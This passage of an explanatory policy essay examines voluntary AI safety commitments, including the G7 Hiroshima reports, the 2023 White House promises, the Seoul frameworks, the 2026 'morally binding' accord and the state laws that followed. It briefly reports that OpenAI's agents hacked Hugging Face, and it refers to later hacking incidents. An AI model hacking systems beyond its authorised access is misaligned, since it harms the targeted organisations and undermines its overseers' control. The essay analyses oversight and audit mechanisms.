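But nobody outside the companies has checked these answers, and a company can have a procedure that fails. OpenAI reported in the first cycle, the year before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack. An examiner who could interview employees might have heard about those concerns, but readers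 of the questionnaire would have learned of them only if OpenAI had chosen to include them.

### Scoring the White House promises of 2023

Researchers can check some promises from outside the companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting on what the models could do, and protecting their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

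In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they divided the promise on model weights into questions about cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

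On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only a few months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Companies did not necessarily break 47% of their promises, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish evidence. Some may have protected their weights well without explaining how. Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for leaving out technical details but a weaker one for saying nothing, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators.

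Other scores are probably too high. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that could produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for taking a relevant step even if they did something else that undermined it.

The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than a year to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House could have made the commitments' effect easier to judge by asking each company for a report at the start and another six months later, but it created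 no way to monitor the commitments.

### The Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, explaining what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk that low.

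Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks. But Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the 2024 Seoul summit, so these three frameworks do not show that the promises made there changed much. The evaluation group METR later found that companies' policies differed widely and had no common threshold for when a capability counts as dangerous.

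It is much harder to tell whether a company has kept its promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) concludes that companies' own reports are the only form of accountability and that no outside body verifies them. Companies can also rewrite their policies. Outside observers thought Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its framework weakened several commitments. Rost rates the voluntary system as failing on four of six criteria, including accountability. These are one person's ratings of how the system works, and they do not measure how many promises each company kept.

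In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 after its own tests found it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). The Seoul signatories promised to make this kind of decision. But OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the summer's hacking incidents, so we cannot tell how much the promise influenced the decision.

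### The "morally binding" accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the cancellation, President Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord with him. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its terms. Each company should have:

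1. Internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but Microsoft was not among the six signatories.

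Trump called the agreement "morally binding" in remarks to reporters. No court could enforce it, but he thought the signatories' standing would uphold it. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," he said, because he and the "biggest people in the world" had signed it. Eastland (2026) reports these remarks in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* and writes that the accord was meant to avoid new government rules. Trump also thought outsiders would find it hard to inspect such complex models.

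Damage to reputation is also one of the main penalties for breaking international promises, so a morally binding commitment may have some effect. But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out that it broke its promise. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public will have little to judge the company by unless it publishes their findings.

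The accord calls for each company to find its own auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year and so have a reason to be lenient. Musk described it differently, telling reporters that the executives had essentially agreed to grade one another's homework. That would have been close to peer review, and rivals might have been demanding examiners.

The accord added less to existing practice than Trump suggested. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that some of the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had committed to independent evaluation. The accord's endorsement of outside evaluators was a bigger change for the administration, because Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called such assessments "pseudoscience".

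The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying they would "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

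### Promises that became law

Several governments have turned similar promises into legal duties.

| Promise | Voluntary version | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce serious risks | Hiroshima code, 2023 | European Union, since August 2025 |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California, since January 2026; New York, from January 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | Hiroshima code, 2023 | European Union; California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours |
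| Use independent auditors | White House accord, 2026 | Illinois, every year from 2028 |

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to the most capable ones. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

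*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA compared the Hiroshima questionnaire with the European rules and found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters the rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% match the rules strongly or partly, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. Ségerie and Salter suggest that companies could reuse the evidence they prepare for the Act when they write their voluntary reports. The law would then support the voluntary scheme, although people usually expect voluntary schemes to lead to laws.

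California did move from promises to law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding AI safety bill. A year later he signed one that protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. The new law was easier to accept partly because the leading companies already did much of what it required. But those companies can no longer abandon their frameworks without breaking the law, and rivals that never signed the Seoul commitments must publish frameworks too. Rost notes that the law covers reporting and gives the state no authority over whether a company releases a model.

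New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The White House accord came two months later, so the large developers that signed it were promising to hire auditors that Illinois would soon require anyway, though they would start sooner under the accord.

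### Whether governments wanted a first step or a substitute

Governments that supported voluntary reporting had different plans for what would come after it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit, so for the European Union voluntary reporting was neither a first step toward legislation nor a substitute for it. European governments could support the G7 code to influence companies elsewhere without giving up their own law.

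The Biden administration seems to have wanted the companies' 2023 commitments to be a first step toward binding rules. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. This fits the problem-solving explanation, because the administration used promises while it worked out a rule and then began to make them binding. But Congress did not turn the order into law, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The companies' commitments formally survived, which placed no burden on the new administration because it had no duty to enforce them.

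The Trump administration has mostly used voluntary promises in place of law. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The September accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and some members of Congress have tried to stop the states from passing their own laws.

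Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives and a supporter of the administration, said that technological change had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. This is a reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but the statute could still require an audit. A law containing only the accord's four steps would require nothing new of the six signatories and would extend the same duties to their competitors. If the administration opposed even that law, it would be objecting to legal constraint itself, as the discretion explanation predicts. Its task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, and could propose such a law then.

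Japan provides better evidence that a government can sincerely prefer soft law. It started the Hiroshima process, and Japanese companies submitted more of the first reports than companies from any other country. Its 2025 AI law has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate. The government may believe that voluntary cooperation works better while the technology is changing, but it also wants to attract AI investment, and light regulation serves that aim too.

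The G7 as a group has shown little sign of wanting the questionnaire to become binding. In Trento it promised to monitor voluntary use of the code, and the 2026 revision mainly made reporting easier and the answers more comparable. The revision did not add outside checks, which would have been a natural step if governments were preparing a common law. Governments could still give the reports more influence without legislating. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, and that governments could consider good reports when awarding contracts. A company might then lose business by staying out or by filing a vague report.
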